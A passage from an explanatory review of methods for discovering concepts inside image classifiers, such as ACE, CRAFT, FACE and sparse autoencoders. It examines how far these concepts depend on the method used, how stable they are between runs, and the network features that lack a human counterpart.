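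The comparison may also favour FACE because Bhusal and colleagues chose its λ, 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and 10⁵ for CelebA, after seeing which values gave good insertion and deletion scores. The other two methods have no such setting.

FACE's concepts sometimes differ from those of the older methods. For a rabbit, CRAFT ranked the head first and FACE the fur on the body. For portraits labelled "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face, which would be useful to know because a network could learn to guess grey hair from wrinkles. But the result shows only that FACE's dictionary preserves the network's predictions and gives its highest score to a concept that people read as facial features. Changing the hair colour in the portraits would test the conclusion directly.

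### Sparse autoencoders: many more concepts

With 25 concepts per class, each vector has to cover a lot. A sparse autoencoder solves the same equation with far more vectors, but allows each image to use only a few of them. It is a small network with two parts:

- u = ReLU(Ea + b) turns the activations a into a long list of amounts.
- â = Vu rebuilds the activations from the dictionary V.

Training adjusts E, b and V to make â close to a while keeping nearly all the entries of u at zero. This sparsity requirement is a fourth restriction on U in Fel, Boutin and colleagues' equation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) likewise treats current methods for recovering concepts as forms of sparse coding, an older technique that describes data as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary.

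Sparse autoencoders use so many vectors because a layer may represent more features than it has units, which is also why Fong and Vedaldi looked for combinations of units. This is known as superposition, and features can share units as long as only a few are present at once. CRAFT's dictionaries are also large in total, with 25,000 vectors for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, or about twelve for each of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50's last layer. But CRAFT learns the vectors for each class separately, so "wheel" may appear once for garbage trucks and again for police vans. A sparse autoencoder trained on images of all classes can use one vector for both.

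*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the usual number of vectors as between 2 and more than 100 times the number of units, which can mean over 100,000 vectors. At a minute each, naming 100,000 of them would take a person about 1,700 hours. Researchers usually collect the images or texts that activate a vector and ask a language model what they have in common, so the names depend on how well that model identifies the shared feature.

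When a method rebuilds activations from concepts, the vector that a concept adds may not be the right one for measuring how much of that concept is present. Suppose "bed" adds (1, 0) to a layer with two units and "pillow" adds (1, 1). Measuring "bed" with (1, 0) would give 1 for a pillow as well as for a bed, whereas measuring with (1, −1) gives 1 for a bed and 0 for a pillow. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) therefore learns two directions for each concept in a vision network, one for adding it and one for measuring it. In one version, the measuring direction must be at right angles to what the other concepts add, as in this example. For pictures of beach houses and bedchambers, the method maps where each concept appears and calculates how much it contributes to the class score.

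*Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to build a concept bottleneck model. It starts from an image encoder trained together with a text encoder, learns a dictionary of vectors for its representations, and picks the images in which each vector is strongest. A language model that can also process images then summarises each group in words. The reason given for finding concepts before naming them is that lists written by people or language models take no account of the encoder, and may include concepts that it can hardly distinguish. Finding the concepts first would also help when concepts are harder to learn than the classes.

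The resulting models were tested on 11 image datasets, including ImageNet and CUB. As with other bottleneck models, accuracy on these datasets is weak evidence of whether the concept names are correct.

Much of this recent work concerns models that combine images and text, but Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to an ordinary convolutional classifier in "The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1" (cited in *Concept-SAE*, 2025). The study covers the network's early layers, where one would expect curves and edges rather than objects such as beds.

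*Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* says that sparsity produces hidden units that each stand for one concept and faithfully represent what the original model computes. Sparsity does encourage units to stand for one concept each, but it doesn't guarantee either property. The training described above doesn't use the class score, so Bhusal and colleagues' objection to NMF also applies here. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the activations closely and still lose a small part that determines the prediction.

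### What people still decide

None of these methods needs concept labels, but each depends on decisions that someone makes before it runs.

| Method | Pieces of image | Layer | Concepts per class | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | segments, at three sizes | late layer | 25 clusters before cleaning | 50 with the class label |
| ICE | positions in the activation maps | last convolutional layer | 5 to 50 | training images of the class |
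| CRAFT | random crops | late layer, then earlier ones | 25 | those the network assigns to the class |
| FACE | random crops | last layer before the class scores | 25 | images of the class |

The image segments that ACE clusters limit the concepts it can find. If every segment of a bedroom photograph shows a single object, a relation such as "pillow on a bed" cannot form a cluster. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that consist of groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be difficult to extract automatically. They chose three segment sizes to capture textures, parts and objects, which are categories people already use.

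The number of concepts is also a choice. Ghorbani and colleagues tried a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number in advance, which typically produced between 30 and 70 clusters. They went back to k-means with 25 clusters because they judged its results the best. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive program that includes ACE, starts with 10 concepts and a much earlier layer, and users can change either setting. For FACE, Bhusal and colleagues found that insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet rose sharply between 5 and 25 concepts and then levelled off. This is a better reason for choosing 25, but the scores measure effects on predictions, not how many concepts the network has.

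Other decisions matter less. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces TCAV's linear classifier with a faster calculation, and reports that the replacement was suitable for discovering concepts when tested with ACE on Inception-V3.

ACE and ICE also depend on human labels in a less obvious way, because someone had to decide which photographs show, for example, a garbage truck. CRAFT avoids this by using the network's own predictions, but people still chose the categories the network can predict.

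The last step is to name each concept. CRAFT returns a vector and a set of crops, and Fel, Picard and colleagues chose the names "dumpster", "truck door" and "two-wheeler" based on what they saw in the crops for "garbage truck". A two-wheeler is normally a bicycle or a motorcycle, but someone who has only the list of names cannot tell whether the crops show motorcycles next to the truck, a bin on two wheels, or a pair of the truck's own wheels.

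## What discovered concepts owe to the discovery method

Nobody hands a list of words to CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder, so it is tempting to regard the concepts they return as the network's own. A layer with two units is enough to cast doubt on this. Suppose one image patch has the activations (2, 1) and another has (1, 2). Each of these pairs of concepts rebuilds both patches exactly:

| Concepts | Amounts in the patch (2, 1) | Amounts in the patch (1, 2) |
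|---|---|---|
| the patches themselves, (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| the units' axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| their sum and difference, (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

If one unit responded to beds and the other to pillows, a person might describe the three pairs as "mostly bed" and "mostly pillow", as "bed" and "pillow", or as "bedding" and "more bed than pillow". All of these descriptions make sense, so looking at the pictures would not be enough to choose between them.

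The rebuilding error is zero each time, so the choice of concepts depends on the restrictions that each method adds. K-means with two clusters returns the patches. PCA returns the sum and the difference, which are at right angles. NMF forbids negative numbers, which rules out the difference but allows both the patches and the axes. Without any restrictions, more data would not settle the choice because, as with ELUDE's added directions, one can mix the concepts with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the amounts.

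### When only one answer fits

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) describes a ResNet-50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds. If a discovery method mixed darkness and glowing orange into one concept, a developer could miss that the dark background caused the error.

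They work out when a method is certain to separate such things. In their setup, a fixed number of components, such as the wingspan and beak length of a bird, determine each image. The network's activations are e = Dz, where z lists the amounts of the components and D is an invertible matrix that mixes them. A method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to recover z from e, apart from the order and the scale. Four sets of conditions make this possible:

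| Method | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| PCA | The amounts are uncorrelated and have unequal variances, and the network encodes the components at right angles. |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | The amounts are statistically independent, and at most one of them follows a bell curve. |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Small changes to different components affect different pixels. |
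| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | The pixel changes are at right angles to one another, and their relative sizes differ between images. |

A plot of two independent amounts illustrates the bell-curve condition. If both follow bell curves with the same spread, the points form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be identified from it. If both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points fill a square whose sides show the directions of the axes.

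DMA and IMA allow the amounts to depend on one another, but they need a network that keeps all the components and ignores everything else in the image. IMA's extra condition excludes cases such as a sky split into left and right halves. If both halves always affect the pixels in the same way, upper and lower halves would explain the data equally well.

Real classifiers meet these conditions only in part. Beds and pillows occur together, which breaks the independence that ICA needs. They mostly cover different pixels, as DMA requires, but the colour and shape of a single pillow cover the same ones. All four results assume that a layer has as many dimensions as there are components. Under superposition it has fewer, so these guarantees don't cover the case for which people use sparse autoencoders.

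When Leemann and colleagues generated images that exactly met a method's conditions, that method recovered the components perfectly. They then trained a small convolutional network on pictures of coloured shapes and scored how well each discovered direction matched a single component, with 1 as the maximum. ICA scored 0.65 when the components were independent. When floor and background colour were strongly correlated, DMA scored highest, but reached only 0.44.

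Leemann and colleagues compared the concepts discovered in a ResNet-50 trained on CUB's birds with CUB's attributes, because the true components are unknown. One DMA concept ranked the birds from black to white and correlated with "primary color: white". This check is sensible, but it measures agreement with human labels, so a concept found only in the network would fail it. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical cases do not strictly meet the conditions for DMA and IMA, and that the quality of the results depends on how far a case departs from those conditions.

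### What cutting up the images adds

The concepts ACE finds depend on how the images are prepared as well as on the clustering, because the network sees enlarged segments on grey instead of whole photographs. Fel, Boutin and colleagues mention that the segments could bias the explanations, and an experiment with concrete shows that this bias can be severe.

Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues (2023), in *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, applied ACE to a VGG-16 that distinguished cracked from normal concrete with 99.9% accuracy. Cracks are the only significant feature in the photographs, so a good method should find them. In the three ACE runs they describe in detail, 80% of the concepts showed normal concrete. Most of the concepts that showed cracks had TCAV scores close to 0, as though cracks counted against the class "cracked". No concept scored above 0.61.

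Several of ACE's steps could be responsible. The edge of a crack is a colour boundary, so the segmentation tends to cut there and remove the crack's surroundings. Enlarging a segment turns a hairline crack into a broad band. ACE also compares these altered segments with whole random photographs, so the direction it learns may partly represent grey filling and blur.

SPACE cuts the images into squares, keeps the 10% that a heatmap marks as most important, and fills a picture by repeating each square at its original size. It prepares the random comparison images the same way. In both reported SPACE runs, the only concept was cracks, with the maximum score of 1.

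Changes of scale probably do less harm on ImageNet, where a police van can be any size in the picture. In quality control the camera doesn't move, and a small hole may be normal while a larger one is a defect.

SPACE cannot return anything that its heatmap filter has discarded, and repeating a square creates seams that were not in the photograph. Posada-Moreno and colleagues scored both methods by how many concepts matched the intended meaning of the class. If a network relied on a serial number to detect defects, a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

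### Another run, another dictionary

If the data do not determine the concepts, repeating the analysis may give different ones. Fel, Boutin and colleagues extracted concepts from several sets of 1,000 images each, paired up the concepts from different sets and measured how much they differed, with 0 meaning no difference. For a ResNet-50, the difference was 0.08 with k-means, 0.14 with NMF and 0.38 with PCA. Of the three, PCA rebuilds the activations best but gives the least repeatable concepts.

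Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained them on about 1.28 million ImageNet images, changing only the random seed between runs. They matched the dictionaries' vectors one to one and averaged the cosine similarities. The table shows their results for DINOv2, a large vision network trained without human labels, with 2,000 concepts per dictionary. TopK autoencoders keep only the K largest activations for each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders set every activation below a learned threshold to zero.

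| Method | Variation in the activations rebuilt | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Autoencoder with a plain sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, an average similarity of about 0.5 between two runs could mean that half the concepts return and the other half are new. It could also mean that every vector came back at an angle of nearly 60 degrees to its old position. Either way, someone who ran the analysis once would have reported many concepts that a second run would not confirm. In one comparison, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in the other run, and its closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

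Their remedy, the archetypal autoencoder, requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. The relaxed version in the table allows small departures from these averages. With the two patches at the beginning, the concepts would have to lie on the line between (2, 1) and (1, 2), and only the two end points can rebuild both patches without negative amounts. This makes the concepts unique, but they would be the patches themselves even if the rest of the network used the axes.

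Some of the stability may also come from the procedure. To save computation, Fel, Lubana and colleagues build the averages from 32,000 k-means centres, and their published outline of the code starts each dictionary vector at one of these centres. If the runs used the same centres, they also had the same starting point.

They therefore tested whether the concepts were correct as well as stable. They made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20, ran them through trained networks and checked whether each object's presence could be detected from a single dictionary vector. On a ResNet-50, accuracy was 82% with TopK and 96% with the archetypal autoencoder. A vector that never responded would already be right for between 56% and 80% of the collages, so 82% is poor and 96% is good. However, the dictionaries had exactly as many vectors as there were objects, and nobody knows that number for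 ordinary photographs.

Directions learned from example images, as in TCAV, can also be unstable. In *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) score them by multiplying their average cosine similarity between runs by how well they separate the concept from other concepts. A direction that separates well (0.9) but varies between runs (0.5) scores only 0.45. The product is a better measure than similarity alone because a method could return the same useless direction every time. Mikriukov and colleagues found that averaging activations, so that each direction has fewer entries, can make the directions more stable.

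### The shapes a sparse autoencoder can find

Different sparse autoencoder designs can also miss different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives from each design how concepts must be arranged in feature space for the autoencoder to give each one its own vector.

In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a dictionary vector responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary. This works if a flat boundary can separate the concept from all the others. If faint, medium and strong stripes have the activations (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), any boundary that puts the medium stripes on the responding side also puts the faint or the strong ones there, so no vector can respond to medium stripes alone. According to Hindupur and colleagues, TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle, but these three lie in the same direction.

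TopK also assumes that all concepts are equally complex, because it uses the same number of vectors, K, for every input. In a test on five artificial clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted the number of vectors to the cluster. But in another artificial test, on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate, their best vectors scored at most 0.5, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

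SpaDE, designed by Hindupur and colleagues, gives each vector a reference point and makes it respond to activations near that point, which would isolate the medium stripes. On DINOv2 activations for ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's vectors matched single classes best, with perfect scores for a few, such as gas pumps and French horns. The concepts in this test were the class labels, so the test favours designs that sort images as people do. Hindupur and colleagues do not claim that SpaDE is best in general. SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and they tested only concepts that exclude one another.

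The design of a sparse autoencoder can also affect how many concepts it seems to find. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes designs that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Suppose the activations for lines of every orientation form a ring. A direction-based autoencoder could reconstruct the ring from a few vectors that span its plane, while a point-based one would represent it with points around the ring, such as "horizontal", "slightly tilted" and "steep". The same ring could therefore be reported as three concepts or thirty.

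### Concepts that recur

Some concepts nevertheless appear repeatedly, which would be hard to explain if they were only products of the method. The two most directly relevant studies measured quite different things.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) group activations into concepts at many layers of one network. They then use a version of TCAV to measure whether a step along one concept brings the activations closer to a concept in a later layer. In a VGG-16, for the class "tow truck", the concepts "wheels" and "asphalt" in the eighth convolutional layer feed into "wheel on the road" in the ninth.

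The method cuts the segments for each layer out of the segments it found in the layer above, so finding wheels in one layer makes finding them in the layer below more likely. The layers therefore do not provide quite independent evidence that the same concepts recur. The links between concepts are more informative, because Kowal and colleagues compute them using the network's weights, which clustering alone does not use. Like TCAV scores, the links can still fail to distinguish things that occur together.

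Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 networks, 99 of them convolutional. They showed each network 22,248 photographs of objects and measured how similar every pair was in the network's second-to-last layer. They used a form of NMF to extract 50 dimensions per network from these similarities. Each dimension assigns every photograph a number for how strongly it belongs to that dimension. They then matched the dimensions between networks and scored how consistently each one reappeared, from about 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect match in every network.

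Scores for how widely the dimensions were shared ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same network agreed at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only about two thirds of the possible maximum. People who looked at the top photographs could not interpret 78% of the dimensions in the lowest score range, compared with only 4% in the highest range, where most dimensions showed a recognisable kind of object.

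Networks with random weights scored close to the minimum, so neither the photographs nor the factorisation produces the agreement by itself. A different set of photographs gave much the same ranking of networks. These controls show that training leads many networks to group photographs in partly similar ways.

The shared dimensions do not show that the networks contain the same concept directions. Rotating a layer's feature space leaves all distances between photographs unchanged, so this method could not distinguish the units' axes from any rotation of them. Two networks can also both group photographs of food together while representing food differently. Removing a shared dimension damaged a network's table of similarities no more, on average, than removing one that few other networks had. Mahner and colleagues did not test how removal affects the class scores.

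All 162 networks also went through the same factorisation, so the study provides little evidence about whether a different method would find the same dimensions. The paper notes that its method cannot recover features in superposition.

### Agreement that counts as evidence

A discovered concept should at least reappear when only the random starting numbers change, because otherwise it cannot reliably describe the network. Agreement between runs is not sufficient, though, because a program that always returned the units' axes would give the same result on every run, even for an untrained network. Comparing the result with an untrained network, as Mahner and colleagues did and as the CRAFT team did for "chain saw", rules out such cases.

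Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different restrictions. If ICE and CRAFT both found wheels, that would mean little, since both use NMF, but it would mean more if k-means, ICA and a sparse autoencoder also found them. None of these studies tested this systematically, and the existing comparisons are not encouraging. For a rabbit, CRAFT and FACE ranked different concepts first, although both build on NMF.

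Agreement between networks on a concept is mainly evidence about what the networks have in common, including the kinds of photographs and tasks people train them on. If most networks group food together, it is reasonable to expect the next one to, but its activations still need checking. Lack of agreement does not count against a concept. The dependence on dark backgrounds in the jack-o'-lantern case could be peculiar to one network, and a developer would want to know about it for that reason.

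The most direct evidence comes from the computation that follows the layer. Fel, Lubana and colleagues compared their dictionaries with the class weights in the last layer of a ResNet-50. With 32,000 vectors, the average similarity between a class's weights and the closest dictionary vector was 0.31 for the TopK autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder. This comparison can only support concepts that resemble whole classes, but one can test other concepts by removing them and measuring how the network's output changes.

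If one class score equals the activation of the first unit and another equals that of the second, the earlier patch (2, 1) has scores of 2 and 1. Removing the concept (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), so the first score drops to 0 and the second stays the same. Removing the sum concept, 1.5 × (1, 1), leaves (0.5, −0.5) and lowers both scores, and removing the patch concept lowers both to 0. Of these concepts, only the axes can be removed to change one class score without changing the other.

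If instead one score were the sum of the two activations and the other their difference, the scores would be 3 and 1. Removing the sum concept would then lower the first score to 0 and leave the second at 1, while removing (1, 0) would change both. This case differs from the previous one only in the weights after the layer. The activations are the same, and every dictionary in the table rebuilds them perfectly.

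## Network features that do not match human categories

A discovered concept can reappear in every run and change the output when removed, yet match nothing on a human-labelled list. Single units can be just as hard to match. In the human ratings of AlexNet's units mentioned earlier, Bau and colleagues included only units with a written description that the raters accepted. That left 57 of the 96 units in the first layer and 194 of the 256 in the fifth. Over all five convolutional layers, 494 of the 1,376 units (36%) had no accepted description.

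These 494 units need not have much in common. For some, the description may simply have been poor. Others may respond to several unrelated things, or to something people have no word for. These cases differ in how much they matter. If a list lacks a word, someone can add it, but a feature that nobody can recognise would limit what any explanation in human terms can do. ("Feature" here means whatever a unit or a dictionary vector responds to.)

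### A test for "no human counterpart"

Failing to think of a word for a feature is weak evidence that it has no human counterpart. A better test has two steps.

1. One group of people studies images that activate the feature and images that don't, then sorts new images into the two kinds.
2. Another group sees no examples and sorts the same new images using only a short phrase.

If the phrase works as well as the examples, the feature matches something people can already describe, even if it is missing from Broden. If only the examples work, people can learn the feature but lack the words for it. If neither works, the feature has no human counterpart that the test can detect. If each person sorts 40 new images, half of which activate the feature, someone who guesses will get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time.

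The test's result depends heavily on the choice of images. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit whose strongest responses often came from pictures of clocks. If none of the non-activating images showed a clock, people could sort the images well by looking for clocks, although the unit responds to curves. The test therefore needs clocks that don't activate the unit, perhaps ones with square faces. It also needs images that activate the unit weakly, because the strongest examples alone can mislead. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) sampled images from ten equal ranges of activation for this reason.

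None of the studies below ran both steps, so the likely result for each feature has to come from other evidence.

### Finer than the words on the list

The simplest mismatch is a feature that people can name but that is missing from the concept list. For example, people described one fourth-layer unit as "horizontal lines", while its Broden label was "crosswalk". In that layer, raters accepted 82% of the descriptions written by people and 59% of the Broden labels. So for many units, a suitable phrase exists but the list lacks it.

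Cammarata and colleagues found ten curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet. Each unit responds most strongly to curves of one orientation and gradually less as the curve turns away from it. The curve's size has little effect on the response, and its colour and brightness have almost none. English has the word "curve", but identifying one of the ten units takes a phrase such as "an arc that opens downwards".

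To check the description, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated one of the units. His four groups were curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned by more than 45 degrees. The groups matched the unit's activations well, and images that activated it strongly almost always contained a curve. This comes close to the phrase step of the test, although the only participant was a researcher who already knew what to look for.

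Weak responses fit the phrase less well. The unit responds in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most images that produce weak responses contain no obvious curve. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by how often it occurs, so an activation of 500 that occurs once in 10,000 cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's total output.

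Cammarata and colleagues suspect that labelling mistakes explain much of the remaining 45%. To see what had caused a response, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by the unit's weights and generated a picture to match the result. The picture showed a faint curve for many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and they suggest that the unit is better than a person at finding curves. They may be right, but the pictures come from the same network being tested. Having a second person re-examine the enlarged images would be a more independent check.

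The word "curve" is also an incomplete description of the units, because they respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. Cammarata and colleagues call this "combing" and found it in many networks. They considered several explanations, including wheel spokes, fur and a shortcut in how the network computes curves, but did not settle on one.

The ten units do not cover all orientations equally well. Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the layer that contains them and found dictionary vectors for some of the missing orientations. A layer can therefore represent a curve at a particular angle even if no single unit does. Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples without showing how common such cases are.

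### Unnamed until someone found them

People had the idea of a curve before anyone looked for it in a network, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in the preceding layer of InceptionV1 that the researchers had not expected. Each responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurred area on the other. Frequency is how quickly brightness changes across the image, so dense feathers have a high frequency and an out-of-focus background has a low one.

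Their evidence for the description comes from several sources:

- They generated images from random noise to activate each unit as strongly as possible. All of these images showed the contrast, even when the procedure rewarded variety.
- Among ImageNet photographs, the strongest responses came from places such as a hummingbird's head in front of a blurred background.
- They drew artificial patterns and varied the angle and the difference in frequency. Each unit preferred a narrow range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

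The weights support the same description without depending on anyone's interpretation of an image. The units that matter most in the layer below fall into two groups, one for fine textures and one for smooth areas. A detector has, for example, positive weights for one group on its left and the other on its right, and negative weights for each group on the opposite side, which is how one would design a unit to detect the contrast.

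These units respond to object boundaries, but also to changes in frequency within a single object, such as where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen. The next layer uses them mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 units there with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries of some kind, often regardless of which side has the detail. Calling them boundary detectors would therefore be wrong about what they respond to, though roughly right about how the network uses them.

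In the proposed test, the phrase "fine detail on one side, smooth on the other" would probably work well. People who had only examples might do worse, because most of the photographs suggest "the edge of something in focus". They would then wrongly reject the music player and wrongly accept a sharp edge between two plain walls. The photographers' word "bokeh", for the look of an out-of-focus area, describes only half of the feature. So this feature was hard to put into words, but other people could use the phrase once someone had found it.

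Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A feature can therefore recur widely even if people had no name for it. In the comparison of 162 networks described earlier, the most widely shared dimensions were also the easiest to interpret, but they came from the second-to-last layer, where one would expect dimensions to represent kinds of object. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined over 200,000 dimensions from all depths of differently built networks and also found shared ones, some semantic and others simple image statistics.

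Animals may use similar features. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded how cells in a mouse's visual cortex responded to 5,100 photographs and trained a network to predict the responses. For each cell, they generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible but that the network predicted would all activate the cell strongly. When the same mice saw these images, the cells responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their best image, close to the predicted 85%.

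For many of the mouse cells, the 20 images shared a fixed pattern in one half of the cell's field of view, while the other half could show any piece of a particular texture. The texture side tended to have the higher frequency. Ding and colleagues suggest that such cells help to find the boundaries of objects. The cells only roughly match Schubert and colleagues' units, which do not need a particular texture. Still, the lack of a word for a feature is poor evidence that biological vision does not use it.

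### Horses with dogs, cats with cars

Other features respond to things that people put in separate categories. In GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found one unit that responds to horses and dogs and a neighbouring unit that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. They call these "concept generalizations", which implies that each unit responds to one broader category. Their evidence is the four Broden images that activate each unit most strongly, which are too few to show whether the category is real.

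If a unit responds to a broader category, members of that category that have not yet been tested should also activate it. If the horse-and-dog unit responds to four-legged animals, for example, cows and sheep should activate it too. If cows do not, the unit is more likely to be polysemantic, or at least to respond to a narrower shared feature such as a type of muzzle. Likewise, if the other unit responds to smooth, pale, elongated shapes, a white airship should activate it and a jet painted black should not. Changing the colour of the jet in a photograph would be a quick way to test this.

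A unit's seemingly unrelated responses sometimes have a single explanation. One unit in a later layer of InceptionV1 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs and found that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. They now think it detects tilted circles, which would explain all of its responses. Another unit, described in AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons*, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which, as far as anyone can tell, have nothing in common that would explain this.

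According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, several groups have reported vision units that seem to respond to unrelated concepts. How unrelated the concepts seem depends on how hard someone has looked for a connection. The cradles, buses and fire escapes in Mu and Andreas's formula looked unrelated until someone noticed that they all had vertical rails.

InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. When Gorton trained a sparse autoencoder on the unit's layer, the unit's activity came mainly from three dictionary vectors: one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last vector was a failure of the method, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. In these, the maximum activation of the vector for both orientations fell, and the maximum activations of the other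 two rose.

This suggests that the layer represents the two orientations separately and that the unit takes part in both. The evidence is not conclusive, because the answer changed with a setting the researcher chose, and no setting is known to be correct. A stronger test would be to remove one of the single vectors and check whether later layers respond differently to the two kinds of curve.

Some of the units without an accepted description may be mixtures of this kind. Gorton reports one that earlier researchers could not categorise. The autoencoder split it into brightness gradients at various angles, contrasts between colours, and more complex line patterns, all of which can be described.

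A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. If a bed adds (2, 1) to the activations of a two-unit layer and a pillow adds (1, 2), both units respond to both objects because neither feature's direction lines up with a unit's axis. There is no superposition, since the layer has two units for two features.

Polysemantic units would pass the sorting test, because people given the phrase "a cat's face, a cat's legs or the front of a car" could sort new images almost perfectly. The test therefore can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a broader category. Distinguishing them requires the predictions about cows and black jets. The sorting test does show that a polysemantic unit has several human counterparts, which is a different problem from having none.

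### Texture, and patterns nobody can see

In each of these cases, people can recognise what the network responds to, but they might use it differently. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. People mostly identified the object by its shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly relied on texture.

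People can recognise elephant skin, so a texture feature would pass both steps of the sorting test. People and the networks differ in how much weight they give a feature when classifying an image. Someone reading an explanation would understand the concept "elephant skin" but would not expect it to outweigh the outline of a cat.

Later work qualifies the result. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found that a network had learned to represent roundness, boxiness and tube shapes, and they cite two earlier studies with similar results. They suggest that the network's behaviour may not reveal what it represents about shape. In *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis, networks trained to imitate human explanations as well as classify images adopted more human-like strategies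 and became more accurate.

Another result from 2019 is the strongest candidate for a feature without a human counterpart. Changes to a photograph that are too small to notice can make a network misclassify it. Ilyas and colleagues changed pictures in this way, for example so that a network classified a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered dog "cat". The labels looked wrong to a person, yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified unaltered photographs much better than chance. The tiny changes must therefore contain patterns that are correlated with cats in normal photographs.

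People cannot see such patterns, so they would fail both steps of the sorting test. A list of labelled concepts could not include the patterns because annotators could not mark where they are. But the patterns may affect units that match labelled concepts. In the attack on the scene classifier described at the beginning, an invisible change to a picture of a ski resort raised the activity of units that matched beds and sofas.

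Curve detectors are similarly sensitive: Cammarata and colleagues drew thousands of artificial curves and found that barely noticeable changes in angle or curvature could shift a unit's activation by several standard deviations. For comparison, the strongest response to any drawn curve was 24 standard deviations above the average for ordinary images. The researchers varied only these two properties, and expect that a search over all pixels would find greater sensitivity. So even a unit with a well-tested name can respond partly to differences that people would ignore, and the name describes its behaviour only on average.

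### Seventy network dimensions and sixty-eight human ones

The examples so far come from single units that someone found interesting. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues compared people and a network more systematically by having both pick the odd one out from sets of three pictures of objects.

The study took the human answers from an existing collection and calculated the answers for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For each set of three pictures, it computed the dot product between the second-to-last-layer activations of each pair, kept the pair with the highest value together, and counted the remaining picture as the odd one out.

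They then described each object by a list of numbers, one per dimension, chosen to best predict the answers. No number could be negative, and most had to be near zero, so that each dimension would stand for a property that an object has to some degree or lacks. They did this separately for people and for the network.

| | People | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out answers | 4.7 million | 20 million |
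| Pictures | 1,854 | 24,102 |
| Dimensions found | 68 | 70 |
| Variation in similarity explained | 82.9% | 84.0% |
| Dimensions that raters found unclear | 5 | 6 |

Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from the network, judged whether each was mainly visual ("round", "green"), mainly semantic (about what an object is or what it is for, such as "food"), or a mixture. A third rater settled disagreements. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network had far more visual and mixed ones. Four other networks showed the same tendency. It was weaker but still present in CLIP, a model trained to link pictures with text.

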